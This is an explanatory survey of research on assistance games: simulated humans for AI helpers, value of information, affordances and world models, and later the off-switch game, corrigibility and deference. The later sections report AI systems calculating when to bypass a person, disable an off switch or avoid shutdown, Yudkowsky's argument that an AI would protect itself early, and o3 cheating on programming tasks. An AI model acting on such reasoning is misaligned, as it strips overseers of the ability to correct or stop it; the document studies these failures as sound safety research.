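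The researchers needed a simulated person for the assistant to help during training, and they compared eight. Two had learned to build near-optimally from the reward alone, and one of these was close to Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of real players. The other three, called piKL models, started from the imitation and searched for moves that would also make progress on the house. The recordings covered only 18 sessions by five people, who played half the sessions alone and half with an experienced player helping.

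The table gives the best version of each kind. The prediction error is the cross-entropy on the moves that real people made when building alone, and it is higher when a model gave those moves less probability.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
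| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The near-optimal builders worked too fast and predicted real moves badly. The imitators predicted moves well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the near-optimal builders did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best.

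In the main comparison of algorithms, the simulated person was an imitator, and the assistant hadn't seen the houses in training. Alone, the imitator took 200 actions, each placing or breaking a block, and finished 71% of the house on average. With AssistanceZero, it took 158 actions and finished 80%, and the assistant built 27% of the house. When a piKL model was the simulated person, AssistanceZero cut its actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper, roughly as companies first train a chatbot on example answers, cut them only to 241.

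Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed participants. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

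The model of the person used here is narrow. It takes the state of the building and the plan as input and returns a probability for each action. The trained versions also use what has happened so far, which lets them account for differences in skill. They don't represent the person's tastes, moods, beliefs about anything outside the grid, or reasons for wanting a particular house. A few hours or less of building by five people was enough to train an assistant that sixteen participants found useful on houses it had never seen.

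The game also removes most of the difficulties described in earlier sections. Participants could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and never changed their minds. The assistant knew that the goal was a house and that every block counted equally. The result shows that an assistant with a simple model of behaviour can handle an enormous number of possible goals, provided that it knows the form of the goal and people pursue that goal fairly competently.

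### Partners trained with and without human data

Earlier research on whether an AI partner needs human data at all mostly used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Carroll and colleagues, compared AI cooks trained with copies of themselves to AI cooks trained with a simple imitation of human players. Those trained with copies did very well with each other but much worse with the imitation human. The same pattern appeared less strongly with real people, where the cooks trained with the imitation had an advantage because they adapted to how the person played. A planning algorithm benefited from a human model only if it had the exact model of the player it was paired with.

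Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead trained an AI cook with artificial players of varying skill. People did better with it than with a cook trained with a model that imitated human play. Training with a wide range of partners seemed able to replace knowledge of any real person.

A pool of artificial training partners prepares an AI only for the behaviour its members show. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. The artificial players differ in skill but not in taste. They are all trained to score points, so they all cook onions, and an AI trained with them learns to work with partners who cook onions. If a person dislikes onions and reasonably fetches only tomatoes, the AI ruins their soup.

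Methods without human data have since improved. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners on deliberately different ways of sharing the work. In one Overcooked kitchen, people paired with its agent, CoMeDi, scored higher on average than people paired with a human expert, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). CoMeDi was the only agent tested that did this.

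The later Minecraft results support using human data, since the assistants trained with simulated people built without it did worst. But each of those simulated people was a single near-optimal builder rather than a varied pool, so the results don't refute the earlier work. The difference between the tasks probably matters too. In Overcooked, both cooks usually know what they are trying to serve and have to agree on who does what. In the Minecraft game, the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's actions, so it needs realistic estimates of how likely a person with a given goal is to take each action.

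### People who are still learning, and people who follow an algorithm

Every assistance game so far assumes that the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options were good. An assistant with the correct model of how they learned improved the results of all four imperfect kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked and only made occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than no assistant, because it treated their early choices as preferences when those choices were partly experiments.

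In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the assistant may seem to need no model of the person. The game has many short rounds. In each one, the person sees what they currently want and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. Their learning algorithms guarantee that, over time, the pair earns on average at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

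The assistant in this game needs no model of the person. For each action the person can take, it keeps a separate record and learns from experience which response earns the most reward. This works because the assistant, unlike the robot in the original game, sees the reward at the end of every round. A kitchen assistant, for example, would have to be told after each drink exactly how good it was.

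The person has to do much more, starting with knowing the reward function and everything the assistant can do. In every round, they use their past preferences to compute a good policy for both players and follow their own half of it. They rarely switch policies, so that the assistant can keep up. A faster version also requires the two to agree in advance on a code that lets the person spell out a whole new policy for the assistant through a series of actions. The guarantee applies to people who run this algorithm, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not claim that anyone behaves this way.

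They also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. The person may want tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, but this assumption rules out the person tiring of tea because the assistant has brought it every day for a month. When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, the paper proves fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn.

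## How the AI's own options decide what it must know

An assistant that learns exactly how good every drink was doesn't need a model of the person. Most assistants never get such reports, so they have to find out at least some facts about the person, which usually takes some of that person's time and patience. Which facts are worth finding out depends on what the assistant can do.

### The value of a fact

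A fact about the principal matters to an AI only if learning it could change which action the AI takes. The value of information measures how much better the AI can expect to do by learning the fact before it acts:

value of information = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown fact, U(a, θ) is how good action a would be for the person, E averages over the AI's beliefs about θ, and max picks the best action. The AI learns θ before choosing in E[max U], but has to choose one action without knowing θ in max E[U].

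After one cup of tea in the earlier example, the AI's belief that the person prefers tea is 0.88. The right drink is worth 2 and the wrong one 0. If the AI brings tea without asking, it can expect 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it will bring the right drink, worth 2. Asking is therefore worth at most 0.24, and less if the answer might be wrong. If the interruption reduces the value to the person by 0.3, the AI should bring tea without asking. The same question would be worth at most 1 at a belief of 0.5, and at most 0.04 at a belief of 0.98.

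An AI that can only switch lights could have the same belief about the person's taste in drinks, but it would gain nothing by asking, because no answer would change what it does with the lights.

A new tool can make it useful to ask about something that didn't matter before. Suppose an assistant knows that a person prefers tea and that a cup made in the kitchen is worth 2 to them, but thinks there is an even chance that they mind spending £4 on a drink. If it has only a kettle, it makes tea either way, so it gains nothing by finding out. Then someone installs a delivery app that lets it order a special tea from a café, worth 3 to a person who doesn't mind the price and −1 to a person who does. Ordering without asking has an expected value of 1, so the assistant would still make tea in the kitchen. Asking first raises the expected value to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so the question is now worth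 0.5, although nothing about the person has changed. A new permission can have the same effect. Once the person's flatmate lets the assistant use their milk, it matters whether the person feels awkward about borrowing things.

The calculation relies on the AI's own beliefs, so an AI that is confidently wrong undervalues asking questions. When the tins were swapped, the AI ended up 98% sure that the person preferred coffee. It would value asking at 0.04, although the answer would have improved the result from 0 to 2. If the AI has never considered some possibility, it will also see no point in asking about it.

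### Questions aimed at the task

Many systems choose questions by how much the answer should reduce their uncertainty about the person. If an AI considers both answers equally likely, asking "tea or coffee?" removes one bit of uncertainty, even if the AI can only switch lights and has no use for the answer. A system that chooses questions this way needs a way to ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect its task.

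Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, propose one for robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. They steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug passes to a person. A robot that trusts every part of the demonstration equally misjudges how much the distance from the person matters.

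Their robot sorts the task's features into those the teacher demonstrated well, those the teacher neglected, and irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. It detects neglect from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant features. It then keeps its belief about the laptop, discards its belief about the distance to the person, and assumes that the apple doesn't matter. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the distance to the person, so the most informative question is a choice between two routes that differ in that distance. The robot can also tell people which feature to think about when they answer.

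In simulations, resetting the robot's beliefs improved its results by 13.0% over a standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. In a later study, twelve people answered questions about carrying the mug. Resetting the beliefs and explaining the questions each helped the robot learn what it should, and doing both helped more. But Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in this study. In the simulations, it sometimes put a well-taught feature on the list, which discarded good information.

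Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, robots that told people to consider only that feature improved quickly and then got worse. The robots learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to weigh it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

### Affordances and partial models

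An AI has to know which actions it can take before it can work out how useful a fact is. In 1977 the psychologist James Gibson described affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers a particular animal. For example, water offers a fish the possibility of swimming, but does not offer it to a land animal.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turn this idea into a definition for AI agents. Each action a has an intent, I_a(s), which is the result it should bring about in situation s. The situation affords the action if the real result is close enough to the intended one:

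d(I_a(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε

P(·|s, a) gives the probability of each real result, d measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, from 0 to 1, and ε is the permitted distance. The affordances are the situation-action pairs that pass this test. For example, the intent of pressing a kettle's switch is hot water. If the kettle works 95% of the time, the distance is 0.05, so pressing the switch in that kitchen is an affordance at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.01.

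Affordances limit which preferences can matter to an AI, though an affordance doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the result. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even when drinking it would be a bad idea, such as shortly before bed.

An agent can use its affordances to build a partial model, which predicts results only for the actions that would work. Planning is then faster because the agent considers fewer actions, and the model is easier to learn from limited data. But if the list of actions is too short, it may leave out the best one.

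A model can also be partial by leaving out details of the results. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when such details are safe to omit. A planner repeatedly estimates how good a situation s is by calculating

E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where A is the action its policy picks, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next situation, v is the value the planner currently gives each situation, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same answer for every policy and every function v that the planner will use.

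For example, one model of a person predicts that they will hum or whistle with equal probability after getting tea, and another predicts that they will always hum. If the AI values humming and whistling equally, the two models are equivalent, and it can use the simpler one. If the AI also has to keep a baby asleep, whistling is worse than humming, so the models are no longer equivalent.

As the planner uses more policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. A full model of the transitions in an environment with 10 situations and 4 actions has 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most 200 of them stay free when the planner uses 4 independent policies and 5 independent value functions, and none stay free when it uses the same 4 policies and 10 independent value functions.

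The most accurate predictor isn't always the best model to plan with. If a model is too small to represent everything, training it to predict as much as possible can miss a version that would have been exactly right for planning. A small model of a person might learn when they check their phone, which happens a hundred times a day, but not which drink they finish.

### What capable agents cannot leave out

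Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. By this they mean an approximation of how likely each next situation is after each action. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any situation to any other. The rules never change.
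- The agent has at least two actions and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can watch the agent pursue different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a robot presses a kettle switch that works with some unknown probability. We ask it to pick up a red or blue mug, then press the switch 20 times. If it picks red, it succeeds when the switch works at most k times, and if it picks blue, it succeeds when the switch works more than k times. A competent robot picks the mug that goes with the likelier outcome. As we raise k from 0, its choice changes from blue to red near the typical number of successes.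 If it changes at 15, the switch probably works about 75% of the time.

A goal with 20 presses has 41 subgoals: one for choosing the mug, 20 for the presses and 20 for their results. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.75, the error is at most 0.10. With 2,000 presses, it would be at most 0.01. We can therefore tell how much the agent has learned about the environment from how well it handles long goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent plans with it. The paper also proves that agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action need no world model, since their choices don't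 usefully narrow the range of any of the probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. The extension depends on goals that refer to the real situation, even when the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

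*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) connects this work to affordances with another theorem. The theorem keeps most of the earlier assumptions, but it lets the agent fall short by more than a set amount, ζ, on a small share of tasks, δ. It also requires that at least one situation afford two actions. Such an agent must contain a partial world model that covers the actions it can carry out. The theorem implies nothing about other actions, so a kitchen robot too weak to lift the fridge doesn't have to know what would happen if it did.

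The chance that the estimate of a transition probability is off by more than φ + ε is at most ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where

φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is a margin of error we can choose, and n is how many times the test task repeats the action. With n = 100, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the error exceeds 0.11 in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

### A test with blocks

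Leaving out useless actions makes planning much faster. If a task needs one particular sequence of six actions, a planner that picks at random from 20 actions needs 64 million attempts on average, and one that picks from 5 needs 15,625. But if a necessary action isn't among those 5, the planner never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally trying the other actions. Their method adjusts how often it tries them, and in this example it needs at most about 41 times as many attempts as a planner using the best fixed rate.

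They then tested partial models on a simulated robot arm told to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and the robot searched these predictions for a plan. The table shows averages over four runs with three blocks.

| Actions the search considered | Search score | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.0 | Did not finish in 10 |
| Those a language model listed as possible | 3.75 | 5 |
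| Those that really were possible | 5.0 | 2 |

The list also helped with five and seven blocks, though results with seven varied a lot between runs. Only a correct list reduced the number of calls to the language model.

Wrong affordances did more damage than this table suggests. In a separate test, the robot had to stack three blocks and predicted results perfectly because it used the simulator itself. It still failed catastrophically when its search was limited and its list of possible actions was badly wrong. A personal assistant could fail in a similar way. If it doesn't know that it has a delivery app, it has no reason to ask about the person's budget, however good its model of the person is otherwise.

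### From environments to people

The argument extends naturally to people, although none of these papers proves that an AI needs a model of its principal. As in an assistance game, the person is part of the AI's environment. If an AI's goals depend on how someone responds, a world model that covers those goals must include the probability of each response. For example, an AI that is good at serving people drinks they finish would need to predict which drinks those will be.

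The proofs for this extension need an environment that doesn't change, but people learn, get bored and remember. A goal such as offering someone tea 20 times and having them refuse at most five times makes little sense, because most people would be irritated well before the last offer. The theorems also concern predictions of what happens, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour don't reveal what the person wants.

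Cifuentes's point about observations also applies here. An AI can observe whether people thank it, so it could be excellent at getting thanked without modeling whether they wanted the drink.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question of what an assistant must remember about a person. Its agent is in one of several environments with different rules and doesn't know which. If two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must hold different memories in each. If two environments call for the same actions at every point and for every goal, they are control-equivalent, and the agent can ignore the difference.

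They illustrated this with a corridor that ended in a fork, where the controls for up and down were either normal or swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, worse than guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory but no information about the controls did so 75% to 88% of the time. After these agents had tried one branch and come back, a simple classifier could determine from their memory, with at least 97% accuracy, whether the controls were swapped.

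If an AI's goal is an empty cup, a tea drinker and a coffee drinker call for different actions, so a competent AI has to remember which one it is serving. Now suppose it serves two tea drinkers, one who likes the taste and one who wants the caffeine. As long as there is tea, the same actions work for both, which makes them control-equivalent. When the tea runs out, coffee suits only the one who wants caffeine, so the AI needs to know why each of them drank tea.

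### A thermostat, a coding agent and a company

A simple thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It has to know the setting but not the reason for it, because no reason would change what it does. Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, shows only that the controller acts deterministically. The theorem is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, which would include the thermostat, but they reply that even a controller that did the same thing in every situation would count as a model. The thermostat needs to predict people only when it gets more options. If it can start heating before they come home, it needs to know when they will arrive. If it can also buy electricity when it is cheap, it needs to know how much cold they would put up with to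 save money.

A coding agent has far more options, but most facts about the user still make no difference to the code. Two users who want a faster program for different reasons are control-equivalent if the same program would satisfy both. What the agent needs to know depends on its permissions. Suppose a user asks it to clear out old log files, and the agent is 90% sure that they want the files gone for good. Deleting the files is worth 1 if it's right and −50 if the user still needs them. Doing nothing is worth 0. Without asking, the agent should do nothing. Asking would let it delete the files only if the user doesn't need them, so asking is worth 0.9. If the agent can also move the files to an archive, worth 0.8 either way, it can get 0.8 without asking and an average of 0.98 by asking, so asking is worth only 0.18. An additional option can therefore make a fact about the user less important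 if the option is good enough whatever the user wants.

Coding agents may not ask questions even when they should. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites tests in which agents given vague instructions rarely asked for clarification and carried on confidently.

An AI that runs a company can dismiss staff, set prices, borrow money and close factories. Each option makes more facts about the owner relevant, such as how much risk they accept, whether they would give up profit to protect jobs, and whether they plan to sell the company soon. The AI's plans last for years and depend on how the owner, employees and customers respond. It also needs many policies and value functions, so few simplified models of the owner would be equivalent to the true one. Christiano thought a simple model of human error might be enough for driving, but he didn't expect one to work for running a company.

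But the AI doesn't need to know all this in advance if it can ask. Before it closes a factory, it only has to recognise that the owner's view could change the decision. Recognising this takes some knowledge of the owner. If the AI has never considered that the owner might care about the factory's town, it will calculate that asking about the town is worth nothing.

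## Orders, corrections and the off switch

If an AI has never considered whether a factory's owner cares about the town, it won't ask, but the owner can still tell it to stop. Following that order seems to take very little knowledge of the owner. The AI has to recognise the order, understand what it covers, and have some reason to follow it instead of its own plan, but it doesn't have to know why the owner wants the factory open.

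### Reading an order in its context

Orders can be wrong too, often because the person giving them didn't foresee the situation the AI would face. Suppose someone tells an assistant to make sure there is always tea in the house. They are thinking of the corner shop, where tea costs £3. One Sunday the shop is closed, and the only tea on the delivery app costs £60. They didn't mention price, but that isn't evidence that price doesn't matter to them, because anyone thinking of the corner shop would give the same order whether or not they cared about price.

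Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this reasoning into a method. A designer writes a reward function for a robot, and the robot treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is the true reward a robot would earn in those situations by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to the designer's choice among all the reward functions they could have written.

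In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures a map of grass and dirt and forgets that lava exists. Any penalty for lava, or none, would produce the same behaviour on that map, so the robot can't infer from her reward function whether lava is harmful. If the map had contained lava, the same reward function would have been strong evidence that lava was harmless.

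Uncertainty about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it, because a robot that maximises expected reward ignores how uncertain that expectation is. The researchers therefore had the robot sample reward functions that fitted the evidence and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this in simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. In the easier version, the robot could identify each type of ground directly. In the harder one, it had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no category for lava. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, the cautious robot headed for a target that both detected. All the robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

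The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things. They didn't test their method with human designers, and their formula doesn't allow for people who make the same kind of mistake every time.

The robot needs to know which map Alice had in mind, but it doesn't need a model of her tastes. Similarly, to follow the order about tea, the assistant would have to guess that the speaker was thinking of the corner shop, which is a small fact about the person.

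### The off-switch game

Some mistakes become visible only when an AI is about to act, so people also need a way to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

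Suppose the robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. This is worth 2 if the person wants them gone and −3 if they still need them, and the robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5
- waiting for someone who never errs: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Waiting gains 0.9, the average harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot doesn't need to know what the papers are or why anyone would keep them.

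Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. They allow a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) × 2 + 0.3 × ε × (−3) = 1.4 − 2.3ε.

This falls below 0.5 when ε is above about 0.39. The robot then calculates that it will do better by throwing the papers away without asking.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. Applied to the papers, the formula shows that the robot has a reason to bypass the person only when the person stops good actions too often. Waiting is worth less than 0.5, the value of acting at once, if the person stops every bad action and also more than 64% of the good ones. If the person allows everything, good or bad, waiting is worth exactly 0.5.

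The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. With the same payoffs, a more confident robot will wait only for a more reliable person:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about robots that learn preferences from what a person communicates. A robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person sometimes errs.

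Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is needlessly unsure does less good for its owner. In their simulations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

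Whether the robot defers in this game therefore depends on how reliable it believes the person is, and that belief can be wrong. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 1.17. A robot that thinks the error rate is 45% calculates that waiting is worth only 0.37, so it acts at once and gets 0.5. It also never learns what the person would have decided, which could have corrected its estimate.

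### Disobeying for the person's benefit

An order can name any action, whereas an off switch offers only two choices. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer what the person wants from all the orders so far, then takes the action it estimates is best. The ideal robot always obeys a person who always gives the best order. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the correct orders.

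This changes when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions in which the robot's model either left out features that mattered to the person or included irrelevant ones. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot with extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still did better than one that followed every order.

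Suppose a café sells small, medium and large coffees, and a robot scores them only by volume and caffeine, which rise together. Someone orders a medium because it is the only size that fits their car's cup holder. The large scores best if more volume and caffeine are good on balance, and the small scores best if they are bad. No weights make the medium the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings another size. If the robot also scored whether each size fits the cup holder, the order would make sense. Scoring the colour of the lid too would do little harm, since the robot could learn from later orders that the colour doesn't matter.

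An AI can therefore know little about what a person wants and still obey sensibly, if it considers a wide range of things they might want. It also helps if the AI doesn't need to know how often the person errs, which β represents. A robot that acts on the single best-fitting estimate takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only scales all the values by the same factor. A robot that averages over all its beliefs is better in theory, but a wrong β can change its actions by giving the orders too much or too little weight relative to its prior.

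Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had ever received. A robot using the best-fitting estimate should nearly always pass, because it can usually find some weights that justify a single order. If it often fails, as it would with the medium coffee, its list of features is probably too short, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and barely worsened them when they weren't.

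### An error the AI doesn't suspect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such guarantees assume the rest of the AI's model is correct, while an off switch is meant to help when something has gone wrong. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the AI counts the −50 as +54. The AI doesn't suspect this.

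A faulty AI always takes the risky action, since it thinks the action is worth at least 2. It loses 50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person orders. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the AI interprets it as evidence about whether the action is worth 2 or 54, and both are better than being off.

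The result improves if programmers make the AI obey shutdown orders without evaluating them. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI disobeys. This earns 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route where nobody can order a shutdown, a faulty one takes that route and the average is negative again.

Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a working AI switches itself off. If the reward only matches what the AI would otherwise have received, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the order would lower its total reward, but avoids the order when doing so would raise that total even slightly.

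Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, carefully checked component instead of the AI's whole model. This component needs almost no knowledge of the person. But as the alternative route shows, it controls only what the AI does after receiving an order, so the AI could still block the order from arriving.

### More rounds, longer plans and costly questions

Deference can also fail without a programming error. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the off-switch result: that the game lasts one round, that the person never makes mistakes and that getting their answers has no downside.

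In an example with 100 rounds and two possible actions, a robot proposes one and the person tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to ask about the other. The post fixes this by letting the person also answer "wait". A person who thinks the other action might be worthwhile would then say "wait", so the robot can infer from "off" that it has nothing useful to propose.

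People are also more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single action, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them. Asking about one small step at a time reduces this problem but takes more of the person's time. When an answer would not be useful enough to justify interrupting the person, the robot acts without giving them a chance to stop it.

The failures in the post are mostly mild, with the robot pausing or looking for more information instead of carrying out a rejected plan. A commenter argued that the person's errors matter less than how well the robot models those errors, because a robot that knew exactly how someone errs could usually still work out what they wanted. The commenter also doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, since hardly anyone could tell what a few bits sent over the internet would do.

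### Learning first and deferring later

As its authors acknowledge, *The Off-Switch Game* leaves out a robot's option to disable its switch, find out what it needs to know in some other way, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on the AI's other sources of information, as well as on well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a dispute about this option between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that an AI uncertain about people's preferences would do best, by its own standards, to avoid shutdown, learn all it can from people and then act on its conclusions. Once it expected to learn nothing more, it would have no reason to defer. It could also foresee this and start protecting itself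 early.

Russell replies that an AI should never become certain of something false unless its starting beliefs ruled out the truth. Even then, he adds, the AI might settle on a reward function so close to the true one that people would get at least 99.9% of what they wanted. Yudkowsky expects any rule people know how to write to end up much further from the true reward function.

According to the post, the crux is whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of people that no further evidence will correct. This can happen in a small case like the swapped tins, where the AI became 98% sure of the wrong drink because it never considered that the person might trust the labels. At that confidence, with the payoffs for the papers, it would wait only for someone who errs less than 3% of the time. Russell's argument therefore works if the truth stays among the possibilities the AI considers, but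 nobody has shown how to ensure that for a whole human life.

### Wanting to be able to correct the AI

In all these models, the AI accepts correction because the correction reveals something about the person's goals. Even the pragmatic robots in the blocks game, which are easier to steer, work this way. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano proposes that an AI should accept correction simply because people want it to. His AI acts on a person's short-term preferences, including the preference for a working off button.

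Suppose the person presses the button just as the AI picks up the papers. A robot in the off-switch game estimates how likely it is that the person has made a mistake. Christiano's AI predicts what the person wants it to do now, which is to stop, even if they are wrong about the papers. It can predict this correctly even if it misjudges the papers, the person's taste in drinks and how often they make mistakes. Christiano argues that an AI doesn't need a very accurate model to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press "off", or that they don't want it to lie to them. Very rough knowledge, such as that people want to be informed and in charge, might therefore be enough.

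He also expects this disposition to help correct the AI's other mistakes. An AI that knows someone's preferences only approximately can still predict that they would want it to understand them better, so it would help them correct it and would build successors that do the same. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, in which an AI that starts close enough moves towards what people want. An AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals may instead turn against people as soon as its version of those goals differs slightly from theirs.

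Rough knowledge of the person is probably enough for the prediction, but the AI may not act on it, as when o3 cheated on METR's programming tasks. Christiano also says his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and that a learned willingness to accept correction could fail in unfamiliar ones.

### Correction as the only goal

If an AI weighs the wish to be correctable, or corrigible, against other goals, those goals can outweigh it. An AI that values being correctable at 1 would not override someone for a gain of 0.5, but it would for a gain of 5. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues that corrigibility should therefore be an AI's only goal. This proposal, called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), appears in a 2024 series of posts that opens with *0. CAST*.

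Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe how developers might train language models whose only aim is to give their principal the power to understand, guide and correct them. This aim is narrower than increasing someone's power over the world in general, which other researchers have used as a goal for AI. Ordinary usefulness is supposed to follow from it. For example, an AI told to draw cats would draw them, because ignoring even one order would reduce the principal's control.

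The paper's examples show how much such an AI would still have to know. The last column is an inference from them.

| Situation | What the AI should do | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The fridge door is open | Close it and tell the principal | Food that spoils can't be restored, and the door may be open for a reason |
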